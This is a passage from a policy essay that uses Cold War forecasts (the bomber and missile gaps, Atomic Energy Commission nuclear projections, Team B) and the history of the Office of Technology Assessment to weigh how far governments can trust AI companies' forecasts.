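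Officials can also compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the government. A misleading statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit, while a bad forecast in a consultation response almost never does. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, its prospectus will have to describe the risks to its business. If the prospectus matched Amodei's essays, that would be good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

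A more direct test is to offer a firm the safeguard without the advantage. Legislators could keep the testing in Anthropic's draft bill, exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and have the government assign the evaluators. A company that wanted a barrier against start-ups would lose interest in such a bill. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which uses the same revenue threshold, so it has already supported one law that burdens it more than smaller rivals. Legislators could ask whether it would also accept government-assigned evaluators.

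## Cold War forecasts from interested parties: bombers, missiles and nuclear power

A legislator can test Anthropic's sincerity with a tougher bill, but may have to wait years to learn whether its forecasts are right. Some older forecasts can already be checked. From the 1950s to the 1970s, American officials planned around predictions about Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and nuclear power, many of which came from organisations that gained when officials believed them. Declassified records show what evidence the forecasters had and how far off their predictions were.

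### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force flew America's bombers and also estimated how many the Soviet Union had. A large Soviet fleet was an argument for a large American one, and for a bigger Air Force share of the defence budget. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no authority to analyse foreign forces, so Air Force analysts supplied most of the bomber figures in the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments that intelligence agencies write for the president.

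On 13 July 1955, American officers at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. The Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a deception in which apparently the same ten aircraft flew past in different formations.

The air show added drama to an estimate that analysts were already making. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes it in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified papers. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it would use the space efficiently, run two shifts and increase production as quickly as American aircraft makers did, and that a second factory would follow. They arrived at about 500 long-range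 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 to destroy its presumed targets. The two figures seemed to confirm each other, though neither came from counting bombers.

Some analysts knew how weak these forecasts were. A March 1956 estimate described forces the Soviet Union could acquire by 1959, but added that "we cannot say with confidence" that it would have them. The caveat had little effect, and Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more that year than President Eisenhower had requested.

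The correction began with CIA economists who estimated the cost of the Soviet armed forces. Edward Proctor's team studied photographs of Bisons and noticed that their tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. From July 1956 the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them.

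In a *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared two successive estimates of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers. In 1957 the agencies had predicted 400 to 600 for 1960. A year later they predicted 100 to 200. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bison heavy bombers and kept about 100 of another type, the Bear, in service, so the later estimate was about right.

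### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas missiles ready by 1961. Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts had simply taken an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs".

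The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, and the aircraft company Convair, which made the Atlas, wanted the orders. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to Convair's president, and Senator Stuart Symington told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions. The CIA checked and still found only six tests. Lanphier replied that a missile needed at least 20 tests to be reliable, so six could not produce the 100 missiles forecast for 1960. He was right that the test count contradicted the forecast, but he concluded that the count was wrong. The error was in the forecast, which benefited his company.

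The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and the Navy was developing its own submarine missile, Polaris. Army and Navy forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were the lowest, and also the closest to the truth. According to Fred Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious.

President Eisenhower had meanwhile received a warning from a committee of private citizens in the Gaither report of November 1957. The committee's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, also sat on the board of RAND, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters. Its members had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the intelligence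 forecasts.

Eisenhower rejected most of the plan, though after Sputnik the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster traced the error to false assumptions about factories. His finding made the president much more sceptical of the missile gap. Eisenhower couldn't explain why in public, because the U-2 flights were secret, so senators who heard mainly the Air Force's figures thought he was complacent.

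RAND's analysts had a similar problem because the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, and RAND relied on the Air Force for numbers. As a precaution, the analysts also tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles, but they didn't know that some agencies were predicting 50. Their arithmetic may have been sound, but the range of assumptions they thought was wide came from one interested source.

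#### What the Soviet Union could build and what it had built

In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now judged what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. His suspicion was reasonable, since Soviet intentions were harder to observe than Soviet factories, and analysts using the new method still projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961.

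Neither method was based on missiles that anyone had seen. When a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites that spring, it could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a programme of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be very hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and officers at its bomber command gave briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, a failure to find missiles showed only that the Soviet Union had hidden them well.

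In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret satellite programme that dropped film from orbit, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. By summer 1961 the coverage was good enough to rule out many suspected missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about Soviet missiles.

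The agencies revised their figures in September 1961, in an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They concluded that the Soviet Union had found its first ICBM too cumbersome and had decided to wait for a better one, a choice they could infer very little about from Soviet factory capacity.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
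|---|---|---|
| Agencies' joint view, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 | 200 |
| Agencies' joint view, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The September 1961 estimate is the only one here whose range for mid-1963 contained the true number. It counted the sites under construction and used the time a site took to finish to project how many would be ready. That method works only a year or two ahead, and the estimate gave no figure beyond mid-1963. The same evidence confirmed one of the earlier alarms, that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe.

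By then the missile gap had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. In March 1961, when his own officials already doubted that the gap existed, he asked Congress to double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new American ICBM. The United States later deployed 1,000 of them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs, so the forecast was not the only pressure for a large arsenal.

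The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it, and pointed to the real surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights. The CIA was defending its own record, but Sputnik would have frightened Americans even if the estimates had been accurate.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for licensing them. The commission also paid for reactor research, lent companies fuel and was supposed to make the industry succeed. It forecast the industry's future size as well, and a high forecast supported its research budget and helped the companies that built reactors, mainly General Electric and Westinghouse.

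In a 1962 report, the Atomic Energy Commission told President Kennedy that nuclear plants could supply as much as two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though it called this figure optimistic. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the White House received the report. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said the commission had not considered nuclear power as part of the country's whole energy supply. Philip Sporn, an influential figure in the electricity industry, thought the commission was exaggerating the urgency of its favourite project. Kennedy did not endorse the report.

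The forecasts kept rising. *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), by the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasting branch, put the most likely nuclear capacity in 2000 at about 1,200 gigawatts, roughly the output of 1,200 large reactors. Electricity companies seemed to agree. By the end of 1974 the United States had 233 reactors running, under construction or on order, with a combined capacity of 232 gigawatts.

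#### Planning on the forecast

The forecast mattered most for the *breeder reactor*. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium and produces more fuel than it uses. Breeders are complicated and expensive, so they make economic sense only if there are enough ordinary reactors running to make cheap uranium scarce. With 1,200 gigawatts of reactors, scarcity looked likely. The case for the breeder and its timetable therefore depended on the forecast.

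In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission made a breeder cooled by liquid metal its most important reactor project. The commission's reactor division ran the project and also calculated whether it was worth the money, in the *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program*. When the division updated the study, its director, Milton Shaw, who had taken the job in 1964 to speed up reactor development, warned in the preface against treating such projections as "absolute forecasts". In 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for meeting its growing demand for clean energy. The estimated cost of a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee rose from $700 million in 1973 to more than $1.7 billion within a few years.

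Demand for electricity then grew much more slowly than the industry expected, especially after the oil crisis of 1973. Reactors also cost more than their buyers had planned. By 1967 companies were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest one in operation produced 255, so their cost estimates were for reactors much larger than any they had tested. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors. In 2000 the United States had about 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, a twelfth of the 1972 forecast. Its reactors produced about a fifth of the country's electricity.

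Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year. If that had continued from 1972 to 2000, demand would have risen 6.6-fold, but it rose about 2.2-fold. This accounts for a factor of about three in the forecast's error, and the remaining factor of four came mostly from the commission's overestimate of nuclear power's share. Private companies also overestimated demand, and they risked their own money on it. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on early plants they had sold at fixed prices. The commission's interest in a high forecast is therefore only part of the explanation.

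#### Splitting the agency

By the early 1970s the commission's two jobs visibly conflicted. In 1971 it learned from experiments that emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core if it loses its water, might not work as designed. Hearings on new standards lasted a year and a half and made reactor safety a national issue. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission through the Energy Reorganization Act. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, nuclear weapons and the breeder reactor.

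After the split, the people who judged a reactor's safety no longer answered to the people who promoted reactors. The split did much less for forecasting, because the breeder's new owner still needed a reason to build it. Congress created the Energy Information Administration, whose head can publish energy statistics and analysis without other officials' approval, only in 1977. Even independent forecasters kept overestimating nuclear power for some years. President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River breeder in 1977, mainly because he feared that the spread of plutonium would help other countries build bombs. Congress kept funding it until 1983, by which time it was hard to argue that the country would soon run short of uranium.

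### Team B

In the 1960s the CIA made the opposite error and underestimated Soviet forces. Its analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match America's ICBMs, but by about 1970 it had more of them. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had shaped the argument about vulnerable bombers, published an attack on this record. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers then asked for a competing assessment, and George H. W. Bush, the CIA's director, agreed in 1976. The CIA's analysts became Team A, and three panels of mostly outside experts became Team B.

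The best-known panel, on Soviet objectives, was led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither report. Few of its members sold weapons, but many opposed the government's policy of easing relations with the Soviet Union and would gain influence if the CIA proved to have been naive. The panel said openly that the organisers had chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

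Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new system for detecting American submarines without using sound, but suggested that one might already be in service. The Air Force had reasoned the same way in 1960 about Soviet missiles that had not been found.

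The official estimate that December was gloomier than earlier ones, and the story soon reached the press. Nitze and Pipes joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and Pipes later worked in Ronald Reagan's White House. Team B was only one of many influences on the arms build-up of the 1980s, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was another.

The Soviet Union had about 235 Backfire bombers in 1984. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overestimated how quickly Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Team B had criticised the agency's estimates as too mild. Soviet generals did plan to fight with nuclear weapons, though, so Pipes had a better case on doctrine than on hardware.

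Team B was made up of outsiders, but it wasn't an independent check, because its members worked mostly from the CIA's own evidence and the organisers had selected them for their conclusions. An earlier group, the Hyland panel, shows how much such a review depends on evidence. Its members were experts from industry, universities and the armed forces who advised the CIA on missiles. In 1959 the panel noticed that the Soviet Union was testing fewer missiles than expected, yet still thought it might have 400 to 500 in service by late 1962. In September 1961 a panel with the same chairman but mostly new members studied the satellite photographs and found no more than 25 working launch pads. Proctor's economists were insiders, and they corrected the bomber estimate because they had found something new to count.

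### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons and draw lessons from one for the other. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful as a warning, and that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson.

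Compute is the closest parallel to factory floor space. A count of chips shows roughly what a country or company could train, as floor space showed roughly how many missiles a factory could make. To forecast national power from that count, an analyst must also assume that the owner wants to use all the chips for that purpose. Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI is an assumption about intentions, like those made about the Soviet Union in 1957. The equivalent of a launcher on its pad would be a model reliably doing a whole job in a real organisation, and the evidence on that is much less dramatic than the evidence on chips.

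Soviet missiles and AI differ in what is hidden and from whom. The Soviet Union concealed its missiles from everybody, including the Air Force analysts who overestimated their number. AI companies sell their products to the public, so a government can test a released model within hours and compare it with last year's. Officials are therefore at less risk than Eisenhower was of being misled about what already exists. Unreleased models and research remain hidden, but the companies making the forecasts can see them, so their forecasts of the next year deserve more weight than Convair's did.

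Once the photographs were good enough, even most people who had believed in the missile gap accepted what they showed. Disputes about transformative AI depend partly on definitions, so a single observation is unlikely to settle them. Correcting the missile gap estimates took about four years, and correcting the nuclear forecasts took longer. Those delays were tolerable because missiles and reactors took years to build. AI develops faster, so a correction that took four years could come after the important decisions had been made.

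People remember the missile gap because the forecast failed, so these cases can't show how often interested forecasters are wrong. Some alarming predictions were right, or not alarming enough. The physicist Leo Szilard warned of an atomic bomb years before anyone built one. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The head of US naval intelligence refused to believe in the Soviet bomb for years afterwards. His service later produced some of the best estimates of Soviet missiles, so a habit of doubting alarms can look like good judgement when the alarm is false. The experts who expected AI models to cross biological risk thresholds only after 2030 made the same kind of mistake as the CIA in 1949, predicting too late a date.

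The US government had no way to make Khrushchev open Soviet launch sites to inspection, so it spent years developing satellites to photograph them. Congress could require American AI companies to show officials their unreleased models and failed experiments, but the access framework of June 2026 is voluntary.

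## The Office of Technology Assessment and the science advisers before it

Eisenhower could doubt the missile gap partly because he had his own scientists to ask. In 1954 and 1955 James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a panel that urged Eisenhower to build the U-2. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, Eisenhower made Killian his first full-time science adviser and brought a committee of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

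About 18 people served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) at a time, most of them university scientists who kept their jobs and advised part-time. They had security clearances, so PSAC's panels could read secret test results and question the engineers who ran a weapons programme. Many had done military research, but few would lose their salaries if the president cancelled the project they were reviewing. They reported to the president, who decided whether anyone else would see their advice.

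### Advice the public could not see

PSAC's panels repeatedly advised against deploying missile defences, mainly because an attacker could overwhelm them with decoys and extra warheads. In January 1967 President Johnson gathered his past and present science advisers and the Pentagon's research directors, and asked whether a defence would work against a Soviet attack. None recommended building one for that purpose. That September his administration announced a smaller system anyway, and justified it by forecasting that China would soon have missiles able to reach the United States. China did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s.

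President Nixon redesigned the antiballistic missile system in 1969 to protect American missile silos, and several former presidential advisers testified against it. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told senators that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a former PSAC member. Panofsky then testified that the two had met by chance at an airport. The system survived a 50–50 Senate vote.

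A worse quarrel arose over the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing, mostly at government expense. In March 1969 a White House panel led by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the funding and kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin testified against the aircraft, using only public information, and told Congress that it would make as much noise on takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The White House released the panel's report that August, after a lawsuit.

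Nixon's complaint was reasonable, since a president can't easily ask frank questions of advisers who may campaign against his decision. But Congress voted on the airliner for two years without seeing the government's best review of it. After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of all PSAC's members, and in 1973 he abolished the White House science office too. Officials called this streamlining, but many scientists blamed the advisers' public dissent, which was probably at least part of the reason.

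### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress had already decided to get its own advice. In 1963 Senator Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

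OTA was governed by a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years, decided which major studies to start and reviewed them before release. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, so its staff could examine other people's evidence but not do experiments.

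The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as could OTA's board or director. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, according to OTA's *The OTA Legacy*. Warner (1984) reported in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that OTA's staff lobbied legislators to request studies the staff had suggested.

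A full assessment took one to two years. OTA set up an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask its members to agree, and OTA staff kept responsibility for the conclusions, so a company on the panel could correct a fact but not block a finding. As many as 100 outsiders might then review the draft. The staff decided which comments to accept, but the director had to send the board a memo listing the main criticisms and OTA's responses.

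The reports set out options for Congress and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. This made it easier for a bipartisan board to approve them. It also meant that opponents could cite the same report, as Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* points out, and that a legislator in a hurry had to work out its implications.

People often quote OTA's totals without saying what they count:

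| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 750 publications | Everything from full assessments to case studies and workshop proceedings |
| 15 to 20 a year | Full reports in the mid-1980s, at about $500,000 each |
| 143 staff | The legal limit on permanent employees from 1985 to 1995 |
| About 200 staff | Everyone at the end, including temporary researchers |
| $21.3 million | The 1995 budget, in the money of the time |
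| $35.1 million | The 1992 budget, in 2019 dollars |

At 15 to 20 a year, OTA would have produced 300 to 400 full reports in two decades, so the 750 that most admirers credit it with were probably not all full reports. Producing 15 to 20 reports a year at $500,000 each would have cost $7.5 million to $10 million, which is within OTA's 1984 budget of $14.8 million. Its 1995 budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars.

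### The X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. One proposed weapon was an X-ray laser that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, was testing underground. A nuclear bomb would heat thin rods, and they would emit beams of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed them.

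Edward Teller, a co-founder of the laboratory who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser to the White House. In December 1983 he wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, by then an arms control negotiator, about Super-Excalibur, a version of the laser that nobody had tested. He said that one module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

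Roy Woodruff, who managed the laser programme at Livermore, thought these letters too optimistic. He drafted a correction to Keyworth saying that the agreement was only qualitative and that the laser was not ready for engineering. He drafted another to Nitze that called a weapon like the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them, and he didn't. Woodruff later described this in a grievance that the Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted. The newspaper also reported that the laboratory had used promising accounts of the laser to win federal money.

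Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), which complicates Woodruff's account. In January 1984, weeks after drafting his first correction, he had sent Keyworth and others a memo that described two of the three disputed results as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". But he also wrote that nobody could yet judge whether the laser would work as a weapon. He briefed Nitze in person for about two hours as well. GAO found that Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to, and that the scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the statements were accurate.

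GAO checked Teller's statements against the laboratory's official ones, without trying to establish who was right about the physics. Agreement between them could mean that both were sound or that the whole laboratory was too optimistic. There was some reason to suspect optimism. In an earlier review, GAO (1986) had described the laser as a research programme with "many unresolved issues" and reported that Livermore's own scientists doubted some of the test data. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that the laboratory soon found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey to give his own view. GAO later refused a congressman's request to retract the 1988 report, according to The Scientist (1989).

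Batzel held back the first correction because he thought Keyworth knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would allow for it. This was plausible, since Keyworth was a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. But Nitze had been a banker and Casey was a lawyer, and they could know Teller's reputation without knowing how far to discount his claims. The officials who heard these claims later told an investigator that they did not feel misled, but people misled by an expert would probably say the same.

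### Calculating an upper limit

While Woodruff was arguing inside Livermore, OTA hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who later became defense secretary, to study the new weapons. For *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) had full access to classified information but used very little of it. He did not know whether the laser would work, so he calculated what a perfect one could do.

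The beam from a rod spreads out at an angle of about 2*w*/*L*, where *w* is the rod's width and *L* its length. A thinner rod therefore gives a narrower beam, until the rod is so thin that light spreads simply from passing through a small opening. That effect sets a minimum angle of about 1.2λ/*w*, where λ is the wavelength. The best rod is the one for which the two angles are equal:

*w* = √(0.6λ*L*)

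The true wavelength was secret, so Carter used a round figure of one billionth of a metre. For a rod five metres long, *w* is about 0.06 millimetres, and the beam widens by about 20 metres for every 1,000 kilometres it travels. At 10,000 kilometres it is 200 metres across.

A one-megaton bomb releases about 4 billion megajoules. Carter thought at most a few per cent could end up in the beam, and he assumed 100 million megajoules. Spread over a 200-metre spot, that is about 300 kilojoules per square centimetre, and he estimated that 20 would destroy a missile. A perfect laser with a spot that size could therefore split its energy among about 15 missiles. From an orbit 40,000 kilometres up, the spot's area would be 16 times larger, and the laser would have barely enough energy for one.

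The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based missiles. Carter's limit did not rule out Teller's desk-sized module, because Super-Excalibur relied on a way of making narrower beams than Carter's rods could produce. But even a brighter laser had to be within sight of the missiles. If the United States kept its lasers at home until it saw an attack, each would have about three minutes to climb high enough for a clear line to Soviet missiles over the horizon. Carter calculated that this would take a rocket many thousands of times larger than the Saturn V moon rocket. Lasers waiting in orbit would be exposed to attack, including by Soviet X-ray lasers. Lasers launched from submarines off the Soviet coast would start closer, but missiles that burned out faster would defeat them. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile with a 25% smaller payload could finish burning in under a minute, before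 it had fully left the atmosphere.

The administration had not defined a near-perfect defence, so Carter chose a generous standard, under which 100 megatons, about 1% of the Soviet arsenal, could still get through. Even so, he judged the prospect of meeting it "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation" or policy. He left open whether a partial defence, for example of missile silos, was worth building.

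Woodruff knew how well the tests matched the predictions, which an outsider could not learn without secret data. Carter's most damaging points needed only textbook physics and a map, so any reader with some training could reproduce them. Cottier and Bye similarly estimate a limit on Huawei's computing power from its cooling units, which the company can't easily hide.

### The attack on Carter's paper

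Within weeks of the paper's release in April 1984, the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw it, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Warner named three groups of experts who had criticised its technical content but gave no example of an error they found. He also pointed out that Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. His strongest objections were about procedure. Carter and an OTA manager had shown the draft informally to an Army office, which told them it contained sensitive material belonging to other departments, but they published it without asking those departments to clear it. A scientist at Livermore complained that the paper revealed ideas the laboratory had kept secret. A Defense Department inquiry found nobody there deliberately at fault.

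The paper had also skipped most of the safeguards that made OTA's work hard to dismiss. It was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend on his own authority. Board members received copies on a Monday, and a senator released it the next day. On Wednesday John Gibbons, OTA's director, read long sections of it to a Senate committee, so reporters and politicians took it for OTA's official view.

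Gibbons asked three experts to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms, and all three advised him not to withdraw it. They were William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the physicist Charles Townes. Warner complained that they were unsympathetic to SDI. The reviewers knew the subject well, and Townes had led two Pentagon task forces on missiles. But Carter had thanked Kent in his introduction and quoted Townes's view that a perfect defence was "quite impractical". Gibbons would have had a stronger case if one of them had supported the programme.

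Warner proposed requiring the board to approve every publication and letting each advisory panel veto part or all of a report it thought biased. Board approval would have slowed OTA somewhat but given it more protection. The panel veto would have given interested parties control of the findings, because OTA deliberately put them on its panels.

### Slower studies with more protection

OTA had already started a full assessment, which it published in September 1985. It chose Guyford Stever, who had become Nixon's science adviser after Nixon abolished PSAC, to chair the advisory panel. Carter was also a member, along with an executive from AT&T Bell Labs and a director from Sandia, another weapons laboratory. The report concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. This conclusion was close to Carter's judgement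 and now had the board's approval, but it was only partly independent of him. Warner had complained that opponents of SDI outnumbered sympathisers on the panel by about four to one.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined the technology in more detail. One of its main warnings was that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. OTA thought there was a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it.

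The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, had published its own study in April 1987. The study group included laser specialists from universities, industry and the weapons laboratories, and the government gave them classified briefings. They could judge the devices themselves, which neither Congress nor most White House officials could do. They concluded that all the existing candidate weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. They also thought it would take a decade or more of research just to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work. Much of the basic physics of the X-ray laser was still unconfirmed. The Pentagon's SDI office called the study too pessimistic, but the government ended work on the X-ray laser in the early 1990s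 without producing a weapon.

Some of the society's authors had a stake in the programme because their employers held defence contracts. They would have been more likely to exaggerate its prospects than to play them down, so their doubts carried extra weight. Unlike Team B's organisers, the group's organisers had not chosen members for a conclusion they already held.

### Slow, partisan and easy to ignore

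Critics most often complained that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports often came well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA published Carter's paper on missile defence 13 months after Reagan's speech, the full assessment after 30 months and the report on software after more than five years. Congress voted money for SDI every year during that time. OTA's supporters answered that its staff also testified, briefed members and wrote short memos while a study was under way. Carter's paper, the quickest of the three missile defence publications, was the least protected and caused OTA the most trouble.

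AI makes this problem worse. If OTA had begun an 18-month study when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it would publish the study in February 2027. By November 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index had risen from 150 to 174. A study that described the best current model would be out of date by the time it was published, though one that examined how forecasters had made their predictions might stay useful longer.

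OTA faced charges of partisanship before the fight over Star Wars. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its work followed the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, who had chaired its board. Warner notes that early critics on the left had called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House, but he thought its quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, a few months before OTA closed, so many of the requests for its work came from Democratic committee chairs. Even if OTA answered those requests fairly, it could look partisan to Republicans.

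Richard Sclove, who studied OTA for the Wilson Center, argued more fundamentally that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, since choosing what to study and which effects to count involves value judgements. Carter's definition of a near-perfect defence was one such judgement, but he stated it openly, so a reader who would accept more or less damage could adjust it.

OTA was also easy to ignore, because nobody in Congress had to respond to its reports. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on colleagues' complaints that most of the reports ended up in a warehouse. Some reports clearly had effects. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants OTA back, credits a 1989 report with changing a law on collision-avoidance systems for airliners. OTA's effect on missile defence is harder to judge. Congress gave SDI less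 than Reagan asked for, but still spent about $30 billion on it by 1993. Budget deficits and the end of the Cold War would have restrained that spending whatever OTA wrote.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and the new House leadership under Newt Gingrich wanted Congress to cut its own budget first. Ron Packard, who ran the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but called its work "serious duplication" of other agencies' work. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

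Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that it "got into trouble in part" because of its prominent work on Star Wars. That work may have lost OTA some supporters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Congress kept OTA for eleven years after Carter's paper and raised its budget from $14.8 million to $21.3 million. In 1995 Morgan had said that OTA was closed because it was small and got lost in the rush to cut. Some Republicans defended it, including Senator Charles Grassley, a board member since 1987. He warned that without OTA, Congress would have to rely on organisations with a stake in the programmes they were describing. According to a 1995 history in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the objections to OTA closely resembled those raised before it was created.

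The House voted to keep a smaller version of OTA by moving its functions to the Congressional Research Service, a part of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions. Representative Henry Hyde said this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

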